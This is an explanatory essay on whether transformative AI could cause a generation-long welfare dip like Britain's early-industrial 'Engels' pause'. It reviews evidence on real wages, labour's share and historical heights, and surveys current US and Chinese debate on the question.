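# Could transformative AI produce a generation-long welfare dip like early industrialization?

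## What a generation-long welfare dip would be, and why early industrialization is the comparison

Between about 1760 and 1870, Britain changed from an economy of farms and workshops into one of factories, steam power and large towns. In the long run, industrialization made people far richer and healthier than their ancestors. The early decades look much worse, because many workers saw little gain in pay even as output per worker rose, and some became less healthy, grew up shorter or lost their livelihoods. The economic historian Robert Allen named this early period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose book *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) described how workers suffered in the new industrial towns. According to Allen's paper *Engels' pause* (2009), output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage grew by only 12%.

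Economists and policymakers now ask whether transformative AI could cause a similar dip in welfare. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would make the economy far more productive, but most people might not gain from it within their own working lives.

### British industrialization in outline

- 1760s to 1780s: Inventors mechanized spinning, the step that turns raw cotton into yarn. In the same decades, as The Economist (2026) recounts, James Watt made steam engines efficient enough to power factories.
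- 1780s to 1810s: The cotton industry boomed. It made up about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s and at least 7% by 1813, according to MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026).
- 1800 to 1820: The power loom spread and mechanized weaving. One loom could produce more cotton cloth than 10 to 20 weavers working by hand at home, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*
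- 1830s and 1840s: Parliament gave industrial cities such as Manchester their own seats (1832), passed a Factory Act regulating child labour (1833) and repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food prices high (1846). By the 1840s railways were the country's main business corporations.
- 1851: The census counted, for the first time, slightly more people in the towns of England and Wales than in the countryside.
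- From 1860: Real wages grew somewhat faster than output per worker, on Allen's estimates, and kept doing so until the end of the century.

The order of the inventions affected how weavers fared. An IMF article (2025) describes how the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s, which increased demand for weavers and raised their wages, before a later machine automated weaving too. Weavers' pay in the 1790s was therefore a misleading guide to how the new technology would eventually affect them.

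### The basic measures

A real wage is money earnings divided by prices, and the choice of prices matters. Dividing by the price of what workers buy, which in 1800 meant mostly food, rent, fuel and clothing, gives the real consumption wage. This measures living standards. Dividing by the price of everything the economy produces gives the real product wage, which determines the labour share: the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries or benefits. The relation is simple arithmetic:

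labour share = real product wage ÷ output per worker

The two wages can diverge. Suppose that over thirty years output per worker and money wages both rise by 30%. The average price of the economy's output stays the same, because manufactures get cheaper while food and housing become 30% more expensive. If workers spend all their pay on food and housing, they can buy no more than before, so their consumption wage is flat even though labour's share of income hasn't changed. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where GDP per worker grew faster than real consumption earnings while labour's share of national income changed little. Allen estimates that labour's share fell. The two historians therefore agree that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but disagree about whether the difference went to owners of capital.

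Another reason the labour share is a poor guide to living standards is that it can fall while average wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that further automation today would have this effect, though wages might fall in some sectors and inequality would grow. The labour share measures how income is divided, so we need the consumption wage to know whether workers can buy more.

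Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that growth in labour, capital and land does not explain. Economists use it as a rough gauge of technical progress. In Allen's figures for 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year. Growth in capital per worker contributed 0.13 percentage points. Land per worker shrank as the population grew, which subtracted 0.19 points. Accounting for both leaves 0.69 points of TFP growth.

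Pay is only part of welfare, so historians also use two measures of health. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at every age stayed at the current year's levels. Infant deaths lower it sharply. If a quarter of babies die in their first year and everyone else lives to 55, life expectancy is about 41, even though nobody dies near that age.

Genes explain much of the difference in adult height between individuals, but when a population's average height changes within a few decades, the likely causes are how much children ate, how often they fell ill and how hard they worked. The height of a soldier who was 20 in 1850 therefore reflects conditions in the 1830s and 1840s, when he was growing up. The surviving records are mostly of recruits and prisoners, who may not have been typical of the population.

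### Dips, lags and generations

A welfare dip is a period in which a group's overall well-being is below its starting level. In a welfare lag, the group's well-being rises or holds steady but falls behind output per person. If well-being and output per person both start at 100, a group whose well-being is later at 95 is in a dip. A group at 105 when output per person has reached 140 is in a lag, because it is better off than it was but has missed most of the growth.

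Both definitions compare a group with its own past, not with how it would have fared without the new technology, which is much harder to know. A dip therefore doesn't by itself show that the technology caused it, since an unrelated war could also cause one. A group can also be above its starting level and still be worse off than it would have been without the technology.

"Generation-long" here means roughly 25 to 30 years, about the age gap between parents and their children. Someone who started work at 15 at the beginning of such a period would be 40 or older at its end, with much of their working life over. A recession is much shorter, with incomes falling for a year or a few years and then recovering as spending does. Accounts of Engels' pause differ on its length. Allen's estimates show no growth in the real wage from 1800 to 1830, The Economist describes wages that barely moved from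 1790 to 1840, and Fortune (2026) puts it at more than 50 years. All of these periods are long enough to count as generation-long, but the accounts describe pay, and flat pay by itself is a lag rather than a dip.

Three cases show how the definitions work.

In the first case, average pay is flat for thirty years while output per worker rises. This is a lag in pay, and it becomes a welfare dip only if something else gets worse, for instance if people work longer hours for the same money or move to places where their children are more likely to die. The distribution of pay also matters, because the average can stay flat while half the workforce gains and the other half loses.

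In the second case, average pay rises while one trade is ruined, as happened to Britain's hand-loom weavers during part of the period. Workers in that trade suffer a dip that may last the rest of their lives, but the working population as a whole does not. The two cases differ partly in how many people are affected. If a technology ruined one trade after another, faster than people could find new work, it would eventually lower average pay, and the second case would turn into the first or something worse.

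The third case, in which pay rises while life expectancy falls, is the hardest to judge. Suppose pay rises by 10% and life expectancy drops from 40 years to 36. Simply multiplying the two gives a lifetime income about 1% lower than before. Someone who values years of life only for the income they bring would see little change, but most people also value being alive for other reasons and would call it a dip. Judging such a case requires some view of how much a year of life is worth relative to pay. Economists therefore build composite welfare measures, which combine income, length of life, working hours and inequality in one index, and the result depends on how much weight each gets.

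### Transformative AI and the choice of comparison

The definition of "transformative AI" already includes a comparison with industrialization. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines it as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with several alternative conditions. The condition most relevant to wages is that AI can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its total wages. AI could also qualify without first replacing most workers, by doing the work of scientists or through a technology such as autonomous weapons.

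Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), objected that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution. Economists have since proposed a numerical threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal define transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Britain's TFP growth rose by a similar multiple during industrialization. On Allen's estimates, it was 0.19% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.69% from 1800 to 1830 (3.6 times the first rate) and 0.94% from 1830 to 1860 (about 5 times the first rate). But that increase took more than half a century and left TFP growth below 1% a year. A modern economy would start from a higher base, so the same multiple would mean much faster change.

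Even if AI's impact matched the Industrial Revolution's in size, we couldn't infer from that who would gain or when. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was larger than that from the Black Death or the two world wars. Thirty bad years would hardly show on a chart of that scale. The Industrial Revolution could be the largest improvement in human welfare on record and still have brought little benefit to many of the people who lived through its beginning.

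Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes today's AI as including general-purpose language models capable of sophisticated reasoning, and agents that can both assist and replace people in many professions. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). That is up from the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026.

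### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting a generation-long dip or lag from transformative AI has three premises:

1. The welfare of ordinary people in early industrial Britain fell or stalled for about a generation.
2. Identifiable mechanisms caused this.
3. Those mechanisms, or close counterparts, would operate in a transition to transformative AI.

Each can fail separately. The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued against the first, claiming that British workers' real incomes rose much more than output per head did, which would make workers the winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds Clark's wage and output series unconvincing.

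The second premise could fail even if the first is true. Some historians attribute the slow growth of wages to bad luck and bad policy, because poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws all made food expensive. If these explain most of the lag, new technology had little to do with it, and there is little reason to expect AI to repeat it. Allen thinks growth itself caused the lag. In his account, new technology raised the demand for capital, profits rose, and wages caught up only after decades of investment had supplied the capital the technology required.

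The comparison could mislead in either direction on the third premise. Li Jia and Zhang Dandan, in Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026) ("Will Engels' pause recur?"), point out that traditional machines usually needed workers alongside them. Accumulating more machines therefore made workers more valuable, which in Allen's account ended the pause. More computing power can instead widen the range of tasks that AI does by itself. The lag may never come if AI lacks the mechanism that held wages back, but it may outlast a generation if AI lacks the mechanism that later raised them.

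### The comparison in current debate

In the United States the comparison appears in official documents, academic research and the business press, and people draw quite different lessons from it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, applies it to countries, opening with how industrializing nations pulled ahead of the rest of the world and then turning to American dominance in AI. The lesson in the MIT brief, which summarizes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, is that workers gain from new technology only when it creates new tasks or new demand for labour, and when they have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list human well-being and transition dynamics among nine "Grand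 Challenges" for economists.

The Economist reported in May 2026 that prominent figures in Silicon Valley often invoke the pause. But *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, calls the story of stagnant wages "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong", and accuses activists of using it to slow AI down. The first claim should be judged on the wage data, and the accusation about motives, even if fair, would not make the story false.

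In China the term has entered public debate about economic policy. Researchers from universities, the state planning agency's information centre, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Central Party School met on 22 October 2026 for a seminar on "crossing" Engels' pause. Eastmoney's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026) reports that they disagreed about how worried to be. Su Jian of Peking University expected technology to increase employment in the long run, as sewing machines and computers had. Zhao Wen of the Academy wanted a slower transition, to give workers more time to adjust. Wang Song of the Party School argued that rich countries had escaped the pause through collective wage bargaining, a growing range of jobs and unequal trade with poorer countries, and that digital technology is now changing all three.

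On 1 December the securities economist Zhang Yi (2026) called the pause a passing stage that China can avoid, in *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？* ("How to avoid an 'Engels' pause' in the AI wave"). Zhang pointed to the government's stated goal that pay should rise in step with productivity. The article attributes the figures of 46% and 12% to Engels's 1845 book, but they are Allen's, published in 2009, and rest on estimates of wages and prices that historians still dispute.

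## Did real wages stagnate?

Estimates of British real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 range from 12% to 46.5% because historians' methods differ. Nobody in 1800 recorded what an average worker earned in a year or what their household bought, so historians have to reconstruct both from scattered account books, bills and price lists.

### How historians build a real wage

The calculation combines pay, working time and prices:

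real annual wage = (pay per day × days worked per year) ÷ yearly cost of a fixed basket of goods

The real wage is expressed as the number of baskets a year's pay could buy. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) gives figures for farm labourers that illustrate the calculation. In the 1780s a labourer earned about 13.3 pence a day, or 3,323 pence (nearly £14) for 250 days of work. Allen's "respectability" basket for one adult includes 234 kg of bread, 26 kg of meat and 182 litres of beer a year, plus other food, fuel, linen and rent. It cost 3.84 pence a day, or about 1,400 pence a year, so the labourer's pay could buy 2.37 baskets.

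Stephenson (2017), in *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, argued that the standard wage figures for English towns between 1650 and 1800 are wrong because earlier researchers took them from bills for building work, not from wage books. The bills show what contractors charged for a day's labour, and the workers may have received less. If contractors always kept the same fraction, the error would affect the level of wages but not their growth. It would distort growth if that fraction changed, or if a series switched from bills to wage books partway through.

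Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2024), in *Nominal wage patterns, monopsony, and labour market power in early modern England*, studied the same kind of records and found that money wages in the long eighteenth century hardly changed for decades at a time, while different organisations in the same place paid different rates for the same type of work. An average wage can therefore move simply because the mix of surviving account books changes. And if money wages stay fixed for decades, most of the movement in a real wage series comes from prices. They link these patterns to monopsony, an employer's power to hold down pay when workers have few other places to go.

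Fairly small disagreements about the price index can double the estimated growth in real wages, because pay and prices both rose so much. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, farm labourers' daily pay rose by 55% and the cost of Allen's basket rose by 36%, so real daily pay grew by about 14%. Had the basket's cost risen by only 20%, the same pay records would give growth of about 30%. To build the index, a historian must decide how much of a family's budget went on bread, rent or fuel, and find a price for each in every year.

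Days worked are the hardest part to observe. Many long-run series assume 250 days a year in every century, close to a modern working year. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth used court records to work out how people spent their time, and his estimates imply as many as 330 days a year during the Industrial Revolution. If the working year grew longer, annual income grew faster than daily pay, but workers gave up free time to earn the extra income.

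### Four estimates for 1780 to 1840

Crafts compares four estimates of growth in the real consumption wage over these sixty years:

- **12%:** Charles Feinstein divided the average earnings of manual workers by a cost-of-living index that he had compiled himself. Historians have widely accepted this series since he published it in 1998.
- **18%:** Allen kept Feinstein's earnings and divided them by a different price index.
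- **35%:** Humphries and Weisdorf used the incomes of unskilled men whom employers hired by the year.
- **46.5%:** Clark used his own series for both wages and prices.

Feinstein and Allen use the same earnings, so the gap between their estimates comes entirely from prices. Prices also seem to explain much of Clark's higher figure. Allen's working paper *Pessimism preserved* (2007) reviewed the sources behind Feinstein's and Clark's price indices and built a new index from what Allen judged the best parts of each. The new index includes some of Clark's changes, which Allen considered improvements, but it is much closer to Feinstein's. The farm labourers' pay in the example above, which comes from an earlier series of Clark's, grew by only 14% when divided by Allen's prices. Clark's 46.5% rests on later and broader estimates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that his optimism comes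 more from his price data than from his wage data.

Humphries and Weisdorf's figure is higher for a different reason. They collected 6,800 payments to unskilled men on annual contracts between 1260 and 1850. Using yearly salaries meant they didn't have to guess how many days the men worked, but they did have to estimate the value of the board and lodging that employers usually provided on top of the cash. They used the cost of Allen's basket. In the 1780s the average man on such a contract received 2,652 pence in cash, and board and lodging added another 1,401.

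They then assumed that men could move freely between day work and yearly work, so both kinds of worker earned about the same over a year. Dividing yearly income by the daily wage gives the number of days a day labourer must have worked each year. On their figures, this was about 305 in the 1780s and 353 in the 1840s. Real annual income rose by 33% between those decades, with real pay per day up 14% and days worked up 16%, so over half of the gain came from extra work.

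The figure of 353 days is hard to believe because it leaves only 12 days off in a year with 52 Sundays. Men on annual contracts may have been earning more than day labourers by then, in which case their incomes would overstate what a typical unskilled man earned. Humphries and Weisdorf tested the opposite case, in which day labourers earned 5% more from 1700 onwards. Their evidence also becomes sparser, falling from 152 payments for the 1780s to 38 for the 1830s and 20 for the 1840s. Annual contracts were becoming less common too, and by 1871 only 16% of hired farm workers had one.

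Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's wage data to Feinstein's. Feinstein's index also covers earnings, not daily wage rates, so the objection to assuming a 250-day year applies less to it. The lower estimates therefore look safer, though 12% could be too low given the doubts about days worked.

The choice of end years also matters, because harvests made food prices jump. In Humphries and Weisdorf's series, growth from 1780 to 1840 is 17%, about half the figure from comparing the two decades. Although the series is fairly optimistic, it shows real pay barely growing for a generation before rising in the 1820s. The income of a worker hired by the year bought 2.89 baskets in the 1780s and 2.94 in the 1810s, a gain of 2% in thirty years. It bought 3.62 in the 1820s, when the basket became 23% cheaper and cash pay held up.

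All these figures describe individual workers. Feinstein also estimated living standards for families, adjusting earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of moving to towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. That is only slightly more than his 12% for individual earnings, even though the period is more than a decade longer and includes some of the better years after 1840.

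### Wages against output per worker

Allen probably overstates the gap between growth in output per worker (46%) and growth in wages (12%). Crafts found that Allen's method and sources give 39% for output per worker. The 12% is Feinstein's figure, and Allen's own revision of the wage series gives 18%. With both changes, output per worker grew about twice as fast as wages, rather than nearly four times as fast.

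Crafts then redid the comparison with newer data. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published annual estimates of British GDP and a GDP deflator, which is a price index for everything the economy produces. Crafts used the deflator to calculate the product wage from the same money earnings as the consumption wage. In the table, 1770 is set at 100.

| Year | Consumption wage | Product wage | Output per worker |
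|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1780 | 105.2 | 97.0 | 104.0 |
| 1790 | 109.3 | 97.6 | 104.2 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 113.8 |
| 1810 | 109.6 | 109.8 | 118.7 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 115.9 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 124.7 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 164.1 |

Crafts's figures show that output per worker rose by 43.9% from 1770 to 1840, the consumption wage by 27.1% and the product wage by 39.8%. The gap between growth in output and growth in living standards is much narrower than in Allen's comparison, partly because the period starts ten years earlier. From 1780, Allen's starting year, Crafts's figures show growth of 38% in output per worker, 21% in the consumption wage and 44% in the product wage.

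The two wage measures diverged because British manufactures became cheap while the things workers bought did not. Britain exported many of those manufactures, and their prices fell so far that a given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. Foreign buyers of British cotton cloth therefore received part of the benefit of mechanization.

### Did labour's share of income fall?

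Labour's share equals the real product wage divided by output per worker, so we can update it from any base year:

share in 1840 = share in 1800 × (growth factor of wages ÷ growth factor of output per worker)

Crafts takes 55.8% as the share in 1800, which is Allen's own average for the 1790s. In the table, output per worker grew by a factor of 1.265 between 1800 and 1840, the product wage by 1.342 and the consumption wage by 1.163. The two wages give different answers:

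- with the product wage: 55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 = 59.2%
- with the consumption wage: 55.8% × 1.163 ÷ 1.265 = 51.3%

The money wages and output are the same in both lines, but labour's share rises by more than three points with one price index and falls by more than four with the other. The product wage is the correct one here because labour's share compares what employers paid with the value of what the economy produced, and both have to be in the same prices. Allen had no annual GDP deflator in 2009, so he used the consumption wage and estimated labour's share in 1840 at 49%.

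Allen anticipated the objection that changes in relative prices were driving his result, so he also calculated labour's share in the money of the time, which requires no price index. He found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Crafts's argument about deflators does not apply to this calculation. However, the calculation depends on GDP estimates from the 1960s, which Allen adjusted to match Feinstein's wages, and most other evidence contradicts it. Allen himself later used social tables, in which contemporaries listed the number and income of families in each class, and estimated labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. In Clark's series, it rises from 57.7% in 1800 to 64.5% in 1840. Robin Matthews and colleagues estimate 57.8% for 1856, while Allen's 2009 figure for 1860 is 44.4%. A large fall in labour's share after 1800 now looks unlikely.

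Crafts does find an earlier fall in labour's share, from 61% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800, but it was back to 60.2% by 1860. Crafts suggests that the term "Engels' pause", if applied to labour's share, fits the late eighteenth century better, and that the fall was short and shallow.

Between 1770 and 1860, income other than wages shifted from land rents to profits. Rents fell from 21.8% of national income to 8.5%, and profits rose from 17.2% to 31.3%. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. There are no direct figures for total profits in these years, so Crafts, like Allen, treats profits as whatever remains after wages and rents. Any error in the wage or rent figures therefore affects the profit figures too. The broad pattern is still plausible, since the country was industrializing and agricultural land was becoming a smaller part of the economy.

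### Is the period a precedent for AI?

Crafts concluded that economists looking for a case in which rapid labour-saving technology badly damaged labour's share "must look elsewhere". Early industrialization does not fit because labour's share held steady and the technology did not raise productivity rapidly. Output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830. Steam engines contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution did not reach 0.41 points until the period from 1850 to 1870, about a century after James Watt's patent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers, so most people worked in trades that the famous inventions had barely affected.

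Newer research also finds slow growth. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that productivity grew by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade, or about 0.5% a year, from 1810 to 1860. Crafts's main estimates of total factor productivity growth are 0.38% a year for 1800 to 1830 and 0.64% for 1830 to 1860, well below Allen's for the same years.

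This weakens a common argument about AI, that workers lost a large part of national income the last time machines replaced labour quickly. But it provides little reassurance, because if early industrial Britain never had a rapid, economy-wide wave of labour-saving technology, we cannot infer from its steady labour share what such a wave would do.

ITIF has used these doubts to argue for more optimism about AI. It first cited Crafts's working paper in a short commentary, ITIF (2020), which compared a 12% rise in wages with a 16% rise in GDP per worker between 1770 and 1820. Its December 2025 article responded to a newspaper column in which James Pethokoukis, who is usually optimistic about technology, warned that AI might bring another Engels' pause. ITIF replied that many prominent economic historians reject the idea that British workers waited fifty years for higher wages. It cited one study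 that found large material gains after 1820 and another that found little change in labour's share between 1820 and 1870. It also pointed to war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth.

ITIF is right that the pause is often exaggerated and that labour's share probably held up. Its evidence that workers gained early is much weaker. Workers could have gained a lot after 1820 and still have waited a long time before then, and on Crafts's figures the consumption wage rose by only 11.6% in the fifty years after 1770. ITIF also cites war debts and bad harvests, but these are possible reasons for slow wage growth, so by citing them it concedes that wages grew slowly. Finally, ITIF says that the economy produced too little extra output for either workers or owners to capture. But on Crafts's figures, real profits per worker rose by about 75% between 1770 and 1830, while the consumption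 wage rose by 14%. The gains to owners of capital came mostly at the expense of landowners.

The ITIF article also makes a smaller error about productivity. It says that growth in labour productivity rose gradually to about 0.8% a year by 1860, but that appears to be Crafts's upper figure for total factor productivity. His figure for growth in output per worker between 1830 and 1860 is 0.92% a year.

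### How slow the growth was

Over sixty years, Feinstein's 12% is growth of 0.19% a year, and Clark's 46.5% is 0.64%. In the next sixty years, from 1840 to 1900, real wages rose by 123% on Allen's figures, or about 1.35% a year. Even Clark's estimate, the most optimistic of the four, has wages growing at less than half the later rate. Growth at Clark's rate would still not be stagnation, and if Clark is right, wages kept up with output.

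The case for a pause in living standards is strongest for the years 1790 to 1830. In Crafts's table, the consumption wage rose by 4.6% over those forty years, while output per worker rose by 20%. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have been 55 by 1830. Wages then grew by 30% over the next two decades, and most of the gap with output had closed by 1850. Crafts's revision therefore still shows a generation-long lag in purchasing power, although he took the wage series from Allen, and a defender of Clark's prices would reject that series.

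Slow wage growth may still have been better than what workers would otherwise have had. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries it could grow by slightly less than 0.5% a year without wages falling. If that older relationship had held, the extra population growth would have reduced real wages by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by 12%. Bouscasse and colleagues also think wages really were flat in this period, and they attribute this to rapid population growth.

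None of this evidence shows a generation-long fall in pay. The consumption wage in Crafts's table never drops from one date to the next. The clearest fall is in Humphries and Weisdorf's series, where the real income of men on annual contracts fell 13% from the 1780s to the 1790s and had almost recovered by the following decade.

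## Did people grow shorter?

Average pay in early industrial Britain stalled but did not fall for a generation. Average height may have fallen for that long, at least among the soldiers and prisoners who supply most of the records. If the whole population grew shorter while pay was flat, the period was a welfare dip and not just a lag. But economic historians disagree about whether people in general grew shorter or the army began to attract shorter men.

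### The records

The long height series come from institutions that measured the people they took in: the army, the Royal Marines, prisons, and the Marine Society, a charity that recruited poor London boys. American historians also use records of students, passport applicants and slaves. Historians arrange the heights by year of birth, not by year of measurement.

Armies usually turned away men below a minimum height, which varied with the need for recruits. The shortest men are therefore missing from the records, so a simple average is too high. To correct for this, historians assume that men's heights follow a bell curve, fit the curve to the men above the minimum, and use it to estimate the average for all men.

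### When did British heights fall?

Floud, Wachter and Gregory (1990), in *Height, Health, and History*, built the best-known British height series from military and charity records. According to Floud's *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980* (2011), average male height rose from the mid-eighteenth century until the late 1820s, perhaps with a pause for boys born just before the Napoleonic Wars. It then fell for men born from the 1830s to the early 1850s and rose modestly for those born after the 1860s.

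Others reworked the evidence and found an earlier decline. In 1993, John Komlos used the army records without the marines and concluded that heights fell between 1770 and 1830. Komlos and Küchenhoff (2012) put the marines back in, weighted each service by its size, and found that heights fell by about 1.6 cm a decade at the onset of industrialization. Their series declines from the 1750s until 1850. Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or pessimists?*, found that heights declined from 1740 to 1865, with a partial recovery only for men born between 1805 and 1814.

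How well the height evidence fits the wage evidence depends on when heights fell. In Floud's account, height rose from 1790 to 1830, the worst decades for pay, and fell once pay had started to grow. In the other three accounts, height and pay did badly at the same time.

Some of the changes in height are suspiciously fast. *18th Century British military stature* examined one infantry regiment in which average height fell from 170.5 cm for men born in 1749–53 to 167.3 cm for those born in 1769–74, then returned to its original level for those born in 1775–78. That is a recovery of about 3 cm in roughly five years, whereas American men gained only 1.8 cm a decade in the early twentieth century, when their height was increasing quickly. The study links the swing to food conditions around the time of birth, but it also found that short men made up a smaller share of peacetime recruits than of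 wartime ones.

Evidence on women comes mainly from convict and prison registers. Stephen Nicholas and Deborah Oxley found that women from rural England grew shorter between 1795 and 1820. Paul Johnson and Stephen Nicholas studied male and female criminals for 1812 to 1857 and attributed large short-term changes in height to changes in who entered the records.

### The antebellum puzzle

In the United States, average income grew by about 60% between 1820 and 1860, yet men born from about 1830 onwards appear to have been shorter than those born earlier. Historians call this the antebellum puzzle because the fall in height began in the decades before the Civil War. The usual estimate is that average height fell by about 1.25 inches (3.2 cm) between men born in 1832 and those born in 1860. Specialists consider even a 1 cm change in a decade biologically important.

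The American evidence is easier to check than the British because the Union Army, which fought for the North in the Civil War, recruited many men and kept detailed records. Most of the debate over whether the declines in height are real has therefore been about American soldiers.

### How a boom can produce shorter soldiers

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, doubt that the records show a shrinking population in either country. Their argument has five steps:

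1. Taller men tend to earn more in civilian jobs, partly because a healthy childhood makes people both taller and more productive.
2. Army pay depends less on height, or on the qualities that go with it.
3. Volunteers therefore come disproportionately from men with poor civilian prospects, who are shorter on average.
4. When the economy grows, civilian jobs improve, and the army loses more of its potential tall recruits than of its short ones.
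5. The average recruit gets shorter, even if the population is the same height as before or taller.

Suppose that half of 1,000 men average 68 inches and the other half 64 inches, so the overall average is 66. In a slump, 50 men from each half enlist, and the average recruit is also 66 inches tall. In a boom, only 10 of the taller men enlist, along with 30 of the shorter men:

average recruit = (10 × 68 + 30 × 64) ÷ 40 = 65 inches

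The army's records would show a fall of an inch although nobody had become shorter.

*Problems of Sample-selection Bias in the Historical Heights Literature* (2013), an earlier paper by the same economists, simulated a more realistic version in which men's heights follow a bell curve around an average of 66 inches. If an extra inch raises civilian pay by 2 percentage points more than it raises army pay, the average soldier is 0.45 inches shorter than the average man. If the difference is 4 points, he is 1.1 inches shorter. The soldiers' heights still look like a bell curve, so the usual check for a distorted sample misses the distortion. Even with 50,000 soldiers, the check found a problem only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would give a false alarm on an undistorted sample.

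Historians can correct for a sample with too many labourers by giving each one less weight, but that doesn't correct for the possibility that the labourers who enlisted were shorter than those who didn't. Differences in who enlisted could also explain why Irish recruits to the East India Company's army were taller than English ones, although Ireland was poorer. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, who discovered the height difference, attributed it to the lack of other opportunities in Ireland.

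### Do heights fall mainly in unrepresentative samples?

Countries with near-universal conscription measured almost every young man, whatever his job prospects, so their records can be used to check the argument. Bodenhorn and colleagues compared 169 samples from 101 studies, covering 40 countries, and counted how many showed a fall in height of at least 1 cm in any decade.

| Type of sample | Share with a fall of at least 1 cm |
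|---|---|
| Conscripts | 20% |
| Volunteer soldiers | more than half |
| Students | more than half |
| Prisoners | 70% |
| Others, such as slaves and passport applicants | about a third |

With region, period, and the size and length of each sample held constant, volunteer samples were still about 45 percentage points more likely than conscript samples to show a fall in height.

Britain and the United States relied on volunteers while France conscripted its soldiers, but France also urbanized more slowly, so French heights may have kept rising because French childhoods were healthier. Comparisons within one country are more convincing. Swedish militia records, which cover nearly all men, show only a brief dip of half a centimetre, while records of Sweden's volunteer army show a sharp fall for men born in the 1840s. In France, students at the elite École Polytechnique grew shorter in the 1820s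 and 1830s while conscripts grew slowly taller.

The economists also devised a test that needs only the military records. Once men have stopped growing, those born in the same year should have the same average height whether they enlist at 24 or at 28. But in the Union Army, men who enlisted late in the war were between half an inch and nearly an inch shorter than men born in the same year who enlisted early. Two samples of British soldiers failed every version of the test.

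Schneider (2018), in *Sample Selection Biases And The Historical Growth Pattern Of Children*, points out that failing this test suggests that the army attracted different kinds of men at different times, but not that this was enough to reverse the trend in height.

### The American decline after correction

Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, accept that later Union recruits were shorter than earlier ones. The early volunteers came from all classes and joined largely out of patriotism, while later recruits were poorer. But Komlos and A'Hearn found that this change in who enlisted affected men of every birth year about equally, so they could remove its effect by comparing men who enlisted at the same time. In each of three recruiting periods of about 90 days, too short for the job market to change much, the men with the latest birth years were 0.4 to 0.8 inches shorter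 than men born in 1831.

Among men who enlist in the same 90 days, those born later are younger. If the army had attracted tall 30-year-olds and short 23-year-olds, heights would seem to fall even if they had not. Komlos and A'Hearn checked for this by comparing soldiers' wealth with that of northern white men of the same age. Soldiers aged 23 had roughly 60% as much wealth as their peers, but soldiers aged 30 had only 45%. The older recruits were therefore less typical of their generation and probably short for it, which would hide part of the fall.

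Changes in pay also count against the objection. Army pay, including enlistment bonuses, rose from 64% to 103% of urban civilian wages during the war. Better pay should have attracted taller men, but recruits got shorter.

The two sides also disagree about which years and people to include. Bodenhorn and colleagues averaged 21 North American samples, weighted by size, and found that height fell by only about 0.2 cm between 1830 and 1890. The results varied a lot between samples. The average height of white male prisoners fell by 1.7%, for example, while that of white female prisoners rose by 2%. Komlos and A'Hearn reply that the decline was over by the 1860s, so averaging up to 1890 mixes the decline with the recovery. They also argue that ten of the samples cover groups whose average height had no reason to fall, such as the wealthy. They estimate a total fall of about 0.9 inches (2.3 cm).

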